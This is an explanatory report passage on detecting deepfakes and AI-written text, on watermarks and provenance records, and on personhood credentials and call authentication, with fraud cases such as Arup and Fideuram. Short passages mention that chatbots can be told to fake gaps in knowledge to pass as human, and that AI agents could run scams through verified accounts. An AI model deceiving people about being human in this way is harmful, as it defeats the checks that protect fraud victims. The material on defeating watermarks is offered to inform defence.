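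Better clues come from how cloning software works. An encoder summarises a person's voice from a sample, an acoustic model combines that summary with a text to predict the sounds, and a third program turns the prediction into audio. Sun and colleagues list faults this process can cause. The accent may slip on rare words, the voice may drift towards an average speaker's, and the software seldom controls habits such as creakiness or a drawn-out last syllable. The researchers expect these clues to matter more as developers remove cruder ones. But these are faults in particular software, so they may disappear, as the mismatched earrings did.

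#### From the laboratory to social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that detectors could perform badly outside the laboratory. The researchers tested freely available detectors on material that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The material comprised 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

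The table shows results for three of them as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50%. For the last column, the researchers retrained each detector on 60% of the new material and tested it on the rest.

| Detector | Original test data | 2024 material | 2024 material, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
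| GenConViT (video) | 96% | 63% | 82% |
| AASIST (voice) | 100% | 43% | 91% |
| NPR (images) | 98% | 53% | 73% |

AASIST got its perfect score on ASVspoof 2019, the collection with the uneven silences. It may not have relied on those silences, but a perfect score on one collection can be weak evidence that a detector recognises imitations in general.

Retraining recovered much of the loss in video and voice, so the fakes did contain traces that software could find, but the detectors had learned the wrong ones. Poor tuning also played a part. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised a simple image detector's score on this material from 63% to 81% by adjusting its training settings, close to the 82% scored by the best commercial image detector.

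Even after retraining, the voice detectors were about 7 percentage points less accurate on other languages than on English. Background music lowered their accuracy by 18 points and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26, and adding music to a fake takes no technical skill. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) notes that the traces left by generation can vary with the recording conditions, the channel and the codec, the method that compresses sound for transmission. An ordinary phone line discards the highest and lowest frequencies, so a detector that relies on them will do worse on the clerk's call than on a studio recording. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors.

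Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial detectors, whose makers had not seen the material. The best correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. The best video detector caught 77% of the fakes, and its other scores imply that it flagged about 21% of the real clips. Chen and Goh's human viewers did about as well, catching 72% and flagging 21%, although the software faced harder clips. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors influenced some of the labels. When the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible faults and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

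#### Results from 2026

Newer video generators have again made imitations harder for software to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, and matched them to 271 real clips. They tested nine research detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. The detectors had AUCs of 76% to 94% on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but only 44% to 70% on the new clips.

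Clips from commercial generators were the hardest to detect. For the two detectors whose results the researchers broke down by type of generator, AUC was 57% and 71% on open-source generators but 35% and 48% on commercial ones. An AUC of 35% is worse than guessing, because it means that, given a real clip and a fake one, the detector usually rated the real one as more suspicious.

These detectors had been trained to find altered faces, whereas the new generators create the whole scene. The results therefore show how detectors perform on an unfamiliar kind of fake, and a detector trained on clips from the new generators might do much better. A live call that uses a face swap is also closer to the older collection. Even the fastest open-source generator needed three minutes on a powerful processor to make five seconds of video, and a slower one needed 33, so a fraudster couldn't use them to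 answer questions live.

People caught only 52.6% of the fake clips, but they wrongly flagged 24% of the real ones as fake. The two figures would be the same if people could not tell the difference at all, so they did better than the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", suggests.

The most favourable recent claim is that 13 systems for detecting fake voices "clear 95%". It comes from the headline of an October 2026 benchmark by Podonos, cited in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about a vendor's own detector. If that means accuracy, it is well above the best result on the 2024 recordings, but the headline alone does not show how well the systems would work on phone calls or against new generators. If one call in 1,000 were fake, a detector that caught 95% of fakes and flagged only 5% of real calls would still be right in only about 2% of its alarms.

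A contest can test detectors against opponents who are trying to beat them. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one in which teams synthesised 480 sentences in the voices of 16 speakers. Their scores depended on the quality of their audio and how well it evaded detectors. The teams building detectors did not know which generators the others would use. Fraudsters have the same incentive to evade detection, and before using a fake they can test it on any publicly available detector.

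Early text detectors performed poorly. OpenAI reported that its detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it in July 2023. That same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, who also risk failing the informal tests people use to spot AI.

Later tools are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in 2025 that Pangram, a commercial detector, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even in passages of 50 words or fewer. They tested it on finished writing such as reviews and articles, so the result may not apply to a chatbot told to use slang and make typos.

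#### What a low score tells the user

A detector has the advantage of needing nothing from the person who made the fake, and it can run on every call, including those nobody suspects. But a low score doesn't show that a recording is real. The Greek newspaper Χανιώτικα Νέα, in *Deepfakes παντού*, summarises a feature in *Science* about Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. Farid examined a video that seemed to show a missile strike in Iran, checking the shape of the explosion, the missile's path and whether sizes matched distances. All these checks suggested that the video was probably real, but he could not be certain, because a good fake would also show no signs of forgery. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that fakes now evade tools Farid created.

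Combining software with a human listener helps only if they make different mistakes, and Sun and colleagues review studies with conflicting results on whether they do. In one, people and detectors tended to miss the same kinds of fake. In another, people were better at recognising real voices and caught some robotic or low-quality fakes that the software missed. The second result suggests using people to review a detector's alarms. But the clerk can't do this during the call, because the fraudster is pressuring her.

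### Watermarks

A watermark removes the need to guess which traces a generator leaves, because the developer adds one deliberately. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known method for text in 2023. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word), and at each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The watermark changes that step:

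1. The software combines a secret key with the previous word to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses the number to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, on a "green list".
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green word.
4. The model chooses the next word as usual, so it picks green words more often than it otherwise would.

The green list changes after every word, so a reader sees nothing odd. Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words, without needing the model itself. If a person wrote the text, about a share γ of the words should be green by chance. For a text of T words, of which G are green, the test is

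$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The top line is how many more green words there are than expected by chance. The bottom line is the standard deviation, which is how much that number typically varies by chance.

Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green at each step and the watermark raises the share of green words to 65%. A text of 200 words then has 130 green words where chance predicts 100:

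$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 4.2$$

Human writing would contain that many green words less than once in 50,000 texts. A 40-word message has 26 green words where chance predicts 20:

$$z = \frac{26 - 20}{\sqrt{40 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 1.9$$

About one human message in 25 would score at least that high, which is far too many for the test to be useful. At this strength, z equals 0.3√T, so a text needs about 178 words to reach a z of 4, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their examples. Most chat messages are much shorter.

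The test can still detect the watermark in a conversation, because it can combine messages. Five 40-word messages from one chat partner add up to the 200 words of the first example. If one watermarked model wrote a 40-word post for each of the fifty accounts in a campaign, the posts together would give a z of about 13, although no single post would be identifiable. The investigator has to choose the accounts for a reason unrelated to their green words, such as that they all appeared on the same day, because choosing accounts whose posts contain many green words would make any group look artificial.

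#### Removing or forging the mark

Rewriting the text weakens the watermark. If a second program replaces half of the words with unmarked ones, the green share in the 200-word text falls to about 57.5% and z to 2.1. The real drop would be larger, because each green list depends on the previous word, so replacing one word also disrupts the test for the next. The watermark is also weak where the next word is predictable. After "Barack", it will nearly always be "Obama", whichever list "Obama" is on.

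Attackers can also forge a watermark. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for under $50, an attacker could learn enough about leading text watermarks from a model's answers to remove the mark or add it to other text, with an average success rate above 80%. Someone could use this to make a critic's genuine statement look AI-written. So a positive result is strong evidence that the match didn't happen by chance, but weaker evidence that nobody forged the mark.

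The simplest way to avoid a watermark is to use a generator that doesn't add one. A fraudster who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer can leave out the watermarking step. Watermarks therefore work best on people who use mainstream products and don't try to hide it. That group includes careless fraudsters as well as honest users.

#### SynthID

Google's SynthID is a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. For pictures, one neural network makes small changes to the pixels and another learns to recognise them, even after cropping or compression. For text, the model generates several candidates for the next word, and SynthID compares them in pairs using secret scoring rules, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. The winners tend to score highly, so a detector with the key can average the scores over a text and check whether the result is higher than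 chance predicts. Google tested the text version on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

In November 2025 Google said that SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items, and it began letting users of its Gemini app upload an image and ask whether it carried the mark. Google extended the service to video the following month. The 20 billion figure doesn't show what share of harmful fakes carry the mark, and a fraudster can use another company's generator. If the app finds no SynthID mark, the user learns only that the image probably either wasn't made with a participating tool or no longer has a mark the detector can read, and a user who takes this to mean "not AI" is worse off than if she hadn't checked.

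On the clerk's call, a watermark would help only if the fraudster used a commercial cloning service that marks its audio, the mark survived the phone line, and the phone company checked for it. The fraudster decides whether the first condition is met.

### Provenance records

Watermarks identify output from particular AI tools. Provenance records can help show that material is genuine. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Users may know C2PA records as Content Credentials.

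Suppose a press photographer has a camera that follows the standard. When she takes a picture, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the date and camera model. It then signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera, and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner. If her newspaper crops the picture, the editing software adds another signed record that describes the crop and links to the first record.

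A reader's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record, uses the certificate to check the signature, and looks up whether a trusted organisation issued the certificate. Some AI generators sign their output in the same way and include a statement that AI made it.

A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since it was signed and that someone with access to the key made the statements. It doesn't prove that the statements are true. If someone photographs a screen showing a deepfake, the camera will accurately record that it took that photograph. Cameras can also sign things they shouldn't. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to get a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken, and Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates.

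#### When a platform removes the record

Social media sites usually compress uploaded pictures and videos to save space. This changes the file, so the old hash no longer matches, and sites often discard the record. They could instead check the record on arrival, show users the result and sign a new record for the compressed copy, but few do. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real.

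A file with no record might be a deepfake that never had one, an AI-generated video that lost its honest label, or a genuine photograph from an older phone. A deceiver can also remove a record by taking a screenshot. As long as most genuine pictures lack a record, a missing one is almost no evidence of anything. If nearly every camera and platform preserved records, a missing one would be a reason for suspicion.

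One remedy is to keep a copy of the record in a database and give the picture a hidden watermark that points to the copy. Software can then recover the record after a platform has stripped it from the file. But people can damage this watermark like any other, and someone has to maintain the database for as long as the picture matters.

Unlike a detector, this system gives honest people a reason to cooperate. A politician who expects opponents to dismiss a genuine recording as fake can publish it with a record, and a newspaper can do the same for its photographs. The system helps the clerk much less, because an ordinary phone call carries no such record. A signature on a video file would not show that the person now on the line is her director, which would require proof of identity.

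### Live tests on calls

On a call, the listener can ask the caller to do something that imitation software wasn't built to reproduce. In 2022 this worked well against face swaps. The software located anchor points on the fraudster's face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and fitted the imitated person's face to them. Fortune (2022) explained that turning the head by 90 degrees hid half of the points, which often made the picture warp or blur. The researcher Yisroel Mirsky suggested asking callers to pass an object across the face, stroke their hair, or cover part of the face with a hand. The software then had to work out, many times a second, which parts of the picture were hand and which were face.

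A lighting test uses the same idea without asking the caller to move. In 2022, Candice Gerstner and Hany Farid proposed changing the colours in a window shared on the caller's screen. The screen's light falls on a real face, so software can check whether the skin's colour changes in step. A face generator would have to reproduce that changing light to pass.

One way to test a voice is to ask the speaker for something other than normal speech, such as humming, whispering or clapping while talking. Voice-conversion software learns mainly from speech and may distort these sounds or leave them out. Govind Mittal and colleagues tested a set of these requests in 2024. On a difficult sample of the recordings, listeners were right 72.6% of the time and detection software was right 87.7% of the time, so the test works better when software also judges the response.

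#### The hand test gets old

El Financiero's *Demuestra que eres humano* (2026), a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says the hand test is already becoming obsolete. On a video call with the magazine, Farid replaced his face with that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The voice lagged a little behind the picture and the eyes looked slightly lifeless, but Farid could scratch his cheek and shine a torch at his head without disturbing the image. He concluded that being on a video call with someone is no longer a reason to trust them.

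The test still exposes some face swaps. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* describes a scammer whose face swap failed within seconds when the other person asked them to hold three fingers in front of their face. The scammer presumably had worse software than Farid.

The two cases fit together if failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Suppose that one in ten unexpected video calls demanding a secret payment is fake, that half of the fakes break up when a hand crosses the face, and that 2% of real calls do too, perhaps because the caller's virtual background swallows his fingers. A caller who fails is then fake about 74% of the time. For a caller who passes,

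$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.98} \approx 0.05$$

Passing the test halves the risk, from 10% to about 5%. If better software means that only one fake in ten breaks up, passing lowers the risk only to about 9%. The result would look equally convincing in both cases, and the clerk can't know how good the fraudster's software is.

#### Trick questions

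Some people use questions instead of gestures. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that expert networks, which arrange paid conversations with specialists, are adding identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars. El Financiero quotes Pranava Adduri, a security executive who asked a customer-service agent to define Navier-Stokes, a set of equations in fluid mechanics. The agent had no idea, and Adduri concluded that he was talking to a person, reasoning that a chatbot would have answered eagerly.

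A trick question works only on a chatbot that has no instructions to hide what it knows. Judges in the Turing-test experiments also took gaps in knowledge as a sign that they were talking to a human, and a developer can tell a model to fake those gaps. Trick questions also fail against a human fraudster using a voice clone, because a real person is answering.

#### Asking the boss to wave

A live test needs the caller's cooperation, and a fraudster can refuse by saying that his camera is broken or that he has no time for games. Creative Bloq's *Worried you're talking to an AI deepfake?* points out that someone who refuses the three-finger test may be using a deepfake. A refusal is some evidence of fraud, but a real director might also refuse, especially if he is busy or offended.

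The listener may not dare to ask for a test. Farid told Bloomberg Businessweek that during a video call with Barack Obama in 2023, he spent ten minutes suspecting that he was talking to a deepfake. He wanted to ask the caller to put a hand in front of his face, which was still a common test then, but he couldn't bring himself to do it, and the caller turned out to be Obama.

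## Can people prove that they are human, or who they are?

Farid would not have had to test Obama if Obama had proved who he was before the call began. Authentication lets real people prove themselves with something an impostor lacks, such as a secret key stored on their own phone, so the listener no longer has to look for signs of a fake. A better voice clone does not help a fraudster produce that key. But the clerk benefits only if the real director normally supplies a proof, so that she notices when it is missing, and only if it proves the right thing.

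### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A proof might show that an account belongs to some human, that its user is one particular person, or that a human wrote a given message. Someone can prove any one of these without proving the other two.

Readers of a political forum mostly need to know that each account has a different human behind it, so that one campaign can't pose as fifty people. A clerk who gets a call from someone claiming to be her director needs to know that it is him. Proof that the caller is human would not help her, because a fraudster using voice-conversion software is human too. A person writing to a stranger on a dating site may care most about whether a human writes the replies. This is the hardest of the three to prove, because the stranger can copy text from a chatbot and still sign it with the key on their phone.

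### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital token that lets someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) base the idea on two things AI systems can't do: pass for a person offline and break modern cryptography. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company behind one such system, World ID. The researchers say they don't endorse any particular system.

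Their definition requires an issuer, such as a government, to give each person at most one credential, and holders to renew it or prove themselves again from time to time so that a stolen one stops working. It also requires the credential to be unlinkable, so that nobody can trace where a holder uses it or connect her accounts at different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

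These requirements seem to conflict, since a forum can't limit people to one account each unless it can recognise someone who comes back. Cryptography offers a way out. Adler and colleagues leave the exact method open, but a common design works roughly like this:

1. The holder's phone creates a secret number and sends the issuer a scrambled version that does not reveal it.
2. The issuer checks that she is a real person it has not enrolled before, perhaps by looking at her passport, and adds the scrambled version to a list.
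3. When she joins a forum, her phone combines the secret number with the forum's name to calculate a pseudonym.
4. The phone sends the forum the pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a secret on the issuer's list without showing which one.

The third step uses a hash function, H, which nobody can feasibly run backwards:

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(\text{secret number}, \text{name of service})$$

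If she tries to open a second account at the forum, her phone produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse her. A dating site receives a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't tell that both belong to her. The issuer knows that she has a credential but can't calculate her pseudonyms, because it never saw the secret number.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers of credentials. A person could then choose which issuers to trust and hold a few credentials, but could not collect thousands.

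### What would 10,000 false accounts cost?

Suppose that a campaign wants 10,000 accounts on a forum that asks only for an email address, and that each account costs 10 cents to set up. If the forum starts to require personhood credentials, the campaign needs real people to obtain them. The cost is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of accounts}}{\text{accounts allowed per credential}} \times \text{price of a credential}$$

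The prices in the table are guesses, chosen to show how the forum's rules and the rental market affect the total.

| How the campaign gets its accounts | Credentials needed | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses only | 0 | $0.10 per account | $1,000 |
| Recruits people to enrol, one account each | 10,000 | $50 | $500,000 |
| Rents from existing holders, one account each | 10,000 | $5 | $50,000 |
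| Rents from existing holders, three accounts each | 3,334 | $5 | $16,670 |

In the second row, requiring a credential makes the campaign 500 times as expensive, but renting credentials removes nine-tenths of that increase. Holders who don't want to use the forum themselves lose little by renting out their place on it, so the price could be low. If the forum didn't track how often each credential was used, a few holders could verify all 10,000 accounts. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear in that case, similar to the operations in which workers now solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) for a fraction of a cent each. At that price, 10,000 verifications would cost less than $100.

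The limit still helps when the forum bans accounts. If the forum bans 1,000 in a month, the campaign pays $100 to replace them under the email rule and $5,000 at the rental price. To rent replacements, the campaign also has to find 1,000 holders whose credentials the forum has not already banned.

Small operations could easily afford to rent credentials. Fifty would cost $250, and a romance fraudster needs only one account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudster could let an AI agent run the scam through his single verified dating profile, but they argue that he would do less damage with one profile than with hundreds.

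### Systems in use in 2026

Four kinds of system already offer some form of proof, but they vouch for different things.

| System | What a valid check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| World ID, after an iris scan | An enrolled human holds this account | Who she is, and who writes her messages |
| Government identity wallet | The details she chose to share, such as her name or that she is over 18 | Whether someone else is using her unlocked phone |
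| Platform badge | Whatever the platform checked, from a payment to a passport | Everything the platform did not check |
| Signed phone call | How well the phone company knows the caller and his right to the number | Whose voice is on the line |

#### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, enrols people with the Orb, a basketball-sized device that photographs their irises and turns the pattern into a code. Engadget's *Sam Altman's eyeball-scanning ID technology debuts in the US* reports that World gives people some of its cryptocurrency when they enrol. Adler and colleagues put sign-ups at 6 million in July 2024. According to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*, World now claims 18 million iris-verified users, who have used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight times each.

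To enforce one credential per person, World has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, which requires a very accurate measurement. Suppose that the software confuses two different people once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{18{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.018$$

That is nearly 2%. If the software confused two people once in a million comparisons, it would reject almost every newcomer. This is a reason to scan irises, which differ more reliably from person to person than faces do.

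This also worries regulators, because a system that must recognise returning people has to keep some information about them. World says it deletes the images within seconds. Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator* describes how World splits each iris code into three pieces and stores them in databases owned by other organisations, including universities. In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority, which leads on World for the EU, found that the company had broken European privacy law and ordered it to delete codes it had collected without sufficient safeguards. World appealed, arguing that the decision concerned a method it no longer used.

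Spain had already stopped World's iris scans in March 2024, after about 400,000 Spaniards had taken part. El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026) lists complaints that World gave people too little information, collected data from minors and did not let users withdraw consent. According to El Periódico's *World, la empresa que escanea el iris, frena su actividad en España* (2026), World returned in February 2026 with a shop in Barcelona but suspended its plans four days later, after a new warning from the regulator.

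Colombia went further and ordered World to close permanently, although nearly two million people had registered there. According to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*, the regulator concluded that World had influenced people's consent by offering money without clearly explaining how it would use their data. World replied that the tokens it offers are optional and that users confirm their consent several times.

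The payments also suggest that credentials could be cheap to rent. El País values the tokens at about €80 a person in Spain. If that persuaded people to have their eyes scanned, a smaller sum might persuade some of them to rent out their credentials. World can make this harder by asking for a new selfie at each use, since the holder would then have to be present.

#### Government wallets

An identity wallet is a phone app that holds digital versions of official documents. EU law requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2 December 2026), a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, partly because the European Commission was still working on certification requirements.

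EU countries' progress on digital identity wallets varies widely. In September, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* placed Italy, France and Finland furthest ahead because they could adapt existing apps, while Sweden expected to release its wallet in 2028 at the earliest. Romania planned a phased rollout from October and a full launch in January 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*. Even finished wallets may not be compatible with each other. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that at a test event in late 2025, 74% of tests between different countries' and companies' systems succeeded, compared with only 44% of tests against the EU's own reference software.

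The wallet's design allows selective disclosure, so a user can prove she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. According to Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor*, the plans also include zero-knowledge proofs. So, in principle, one app could prove her name to a bank and prove to a forum only that she is human.

The first version of Germany's EUDI Wallet, due on 2 January 2027, will not include pseudonymous logins, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. A study for the German consumer federation found that services could link a user's activity by combining the signed data they receive from the user's wallet. A wallet with that weakness would not meet Adler and colleagues' unlinkability requirement.

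#### Platform badges

Most people encounter verification as a badge on a profile, and what the badge means depends on what the platform checked. When Twitter began selling its blue tick for $8 a month, the tick showed only that someone had paid. Soon afterwards, in November 2022, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free.

Platforms increasingly use outside verifiers. Tinder uses World ID to check ages in Japan and has extended support to the United States. Its product chief said that a check which used to take half an hour now takes two minutes. But World offers three levels of assurance: a selfie, an official document and an iris scan. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can forge a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, so a badge based on a selfie is much weaker evidence than one based on an iris scan.

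World's tool for Zoom puts a badge on a participant's video after a face check. World describes this as proof that the participant is a real human and not a deepfake, but the clerk also needs to know that he is her director. Her employer is in a better position to prove that. Its staff have met the director, and it gave him his work account, so it can require him to sign in to that account before a meeting.

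Matt Moynahan, who runs the competitor GetReal Security, objects that World's check covers only a single moment and relies on one physical trait. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reports World's reply that its new version can confirm that the same person is present throughout a session. Both companies have a commercial stake in the dispute, and neither has offered a published attack test to settle it.

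#### Signed phone calls

On an ordinary phone line, the clerk's best available proof is a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which most American phone companies must use to stop callers from displaying a number that isn't theirs. The caller's phone company sends the number, a grade and a digital signature with the call, and the clerk's phone company checks the signature. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a rule proposal from the US communications regulator, explains the grades. An A means the caller's company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified the number. A C means it can vouch for neither, for example because the call came from abroad.

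None of the grades verifies the speaker's voice. If a fraudster rents a number in his own name, his call can correctly receive an A even if he impersonates the finance director. The grade helps only if he tries to display the director's number and his phone company grades the call honestly.

Some phone companies give an A, the top rating, to calls that display a number the caller has no right to use. Lingo Telecom did this for 3,978 calls that carried an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, shops and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B. The body that governs the system can withdraw a company's permission to sign calls, but it told the FCC that, apart from cases in which the FCC had taken action, it had done so permanently only over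 unpaid fees or missing revenue data.

Coverage is also incomplete, because the signatures travel only over internet-based phone networks. TNS (2025), a telecoms data company, found that 84% of calls between the largest American carriers carried a verified signature in the first half of 2025. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrive signed and 33.8% arrive with an A across a wider range of companies.

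An A grade is some evidence that a call is honest, but only weak evidence. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, classed 1.6% of A calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C calls. But the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

### The case against proving personhood

#### Tracking

Critics fear that a proof of personhood will become a record of everything a person does online. Adler and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse, because websites overwhelmed by AI accounts may start asking for passports. They argue that a credential showing only that its holder is a person would spare people that. This argument depends on unlinkability, which the German wallet may lack at launch. Even a perfectly private credential would not stop a site from recognising someone by their browser.

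When checking identity takes one tap, websites may start to demand it where they never did before, a risk that Mediafax calls over-identification. People would then have to identify themselves just to read or comment. Cryptography can limit what a site learns from each check, but it can't stop the site from asking for more.

#### People without documents

About 850 million people have no official identity document, as Adler and colleagues note, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep one. If credentials depend on passports, websites that require credentials will shut these people out. Older people who find the technology difficult may also give up on it, though they are frequent targets of the fraud it is meant to prevent.

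Adler and colleagues suggest accepting several kinds of issuer, including some that rely on biometrics or on people vouching for each other. They also suggest using credentials to unlock extra features rather than basic access. Both would help, but they would weaken security somewhat. A fraudster will apply to the least careful issuer that a site accepts, so each issuer added to include more people has to check applicants about as well as the others do. If verification is optional, readers may still discount what unverified people write.

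#### Dependence on the issuer

An issuer decides who counts as a person for every service that relies on its credentials. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and unlinkability would make the accounts using them hard to pick out. Adler and colleagues propose independent audits and a choice of issuers. An auditor could compare the number of credentials with the number of people the issuer has enrolled.

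Users can also lose support when an issuer leaves a country. In September 2026, the identity company Yoti withdrew its app from Spain after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates, though an appeal might bring the app back. World plans to shrink in most of its markets and concentrate on five countries, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. People who enrolled outside those five may find it harder to get help or renew a credential.

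Websites gain power as well. The rule that stops a banned spammer from opening another account also stops someone the site banned by mistake.

#### Stolen and lost credentials

If a thief takes an unlocked phone, he may be able to pass for its owner wherever the wallet works. Issuers can cancel and replace stolen credentials, but if replacement is easy, a dishonest holder can sell her credential, report it stolen and get another. If it is hard, an honest person who loses her phone also loses access to her accounts. Credentials that expire sooner limit the damage from theft, but everyone has to renew them more often.

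Biometric data is especially risky to store because nobody can replace an iris. El País warns that someone who obtained a stored iris code could impersonate its owner. World's users can change the cryptographic keys attached to their accounts, which helps if a thief copies a key but not if the iris code leaks. Scammers can also exploit enrolment. Adler and colleagues describe a malicious website that tells visitors to upload their identity cards to "re-authenticate". People used to such requests would be easier to fool.

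#### Letting an AI speak

A credential shows that a person enrolled, and perhaps that she was present at the last check, but she can then hand the account to an AI system. Some companies encourage this. World's AgentKit lets AI agents prove that they act for a verified human, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has since brought agent verification to its banking tools.

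Adler and colleagues see this as a benefit when the AI identifies itself. A buyer on a marketplace could check that the agent selling a bicycle acts for a real person, and the site could suspend that person if the agent cheats. They concede that undisclosed delegation is hard to catch, although account activity at all hours may reveal it.

A credential holder may also gradually delegate more to an AI without meaning to deceive anyone. Leibo and colleagues imagine a person whose AI assistant first handles her schedule and then takes over more tasks, until she passively approves plans that it started. Her credential would remain valid. On a dating site, her badge would correctly show that she is a real woman, but a man writing to her could grow fond of messages that her assistant wrote and she barely read.

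## Which checks stop an impersonator nobody has recognised?

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design company, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The message asked for a secret transaction, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake made from public recordings, according to Business Insider, which cites the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK.

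The employee put aside his initial suspicions, according to Fortune (2024). Over about a week, he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters. All the money had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

Arup would not discuss details while the police were investigating, so its rules for approving payments are unclear. Either they didn't require anyone to contact the real chief financial officer before paying, or somebody skipped that step. The employee did check, in a sense, because he saw and heard what appeared to be his colleagues before he paid, but the fraudsters had arranged the call. A useful check has to use evidence from a source the fraudsters don't control.

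### Calling back on a known number

The clerk's call to her director's number in the company directory is a separate-channel check, which confirms a request by a route the requester did not choose. A fraudster who calls her can fake the number on her screen, but he would need control of the director's phone or line to answer her call.

Some criminals do take over phone lines by getting the phone company to move a victim's number to their own SIM card. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 971 complaints of this, with losses of $17.4 million. By comparison, it lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

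More often, the fraudster fakes the confirmation too. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice* relays what two unnamed people told Reuters about a fraud in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for help with an urgent overseas transaction. A phone call in the cloned voice of a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman told the finance department to pay, and the bank sent about €95 million abroad. It later noticed irregularities and recovered about €53 million with help from authorities in several countries.

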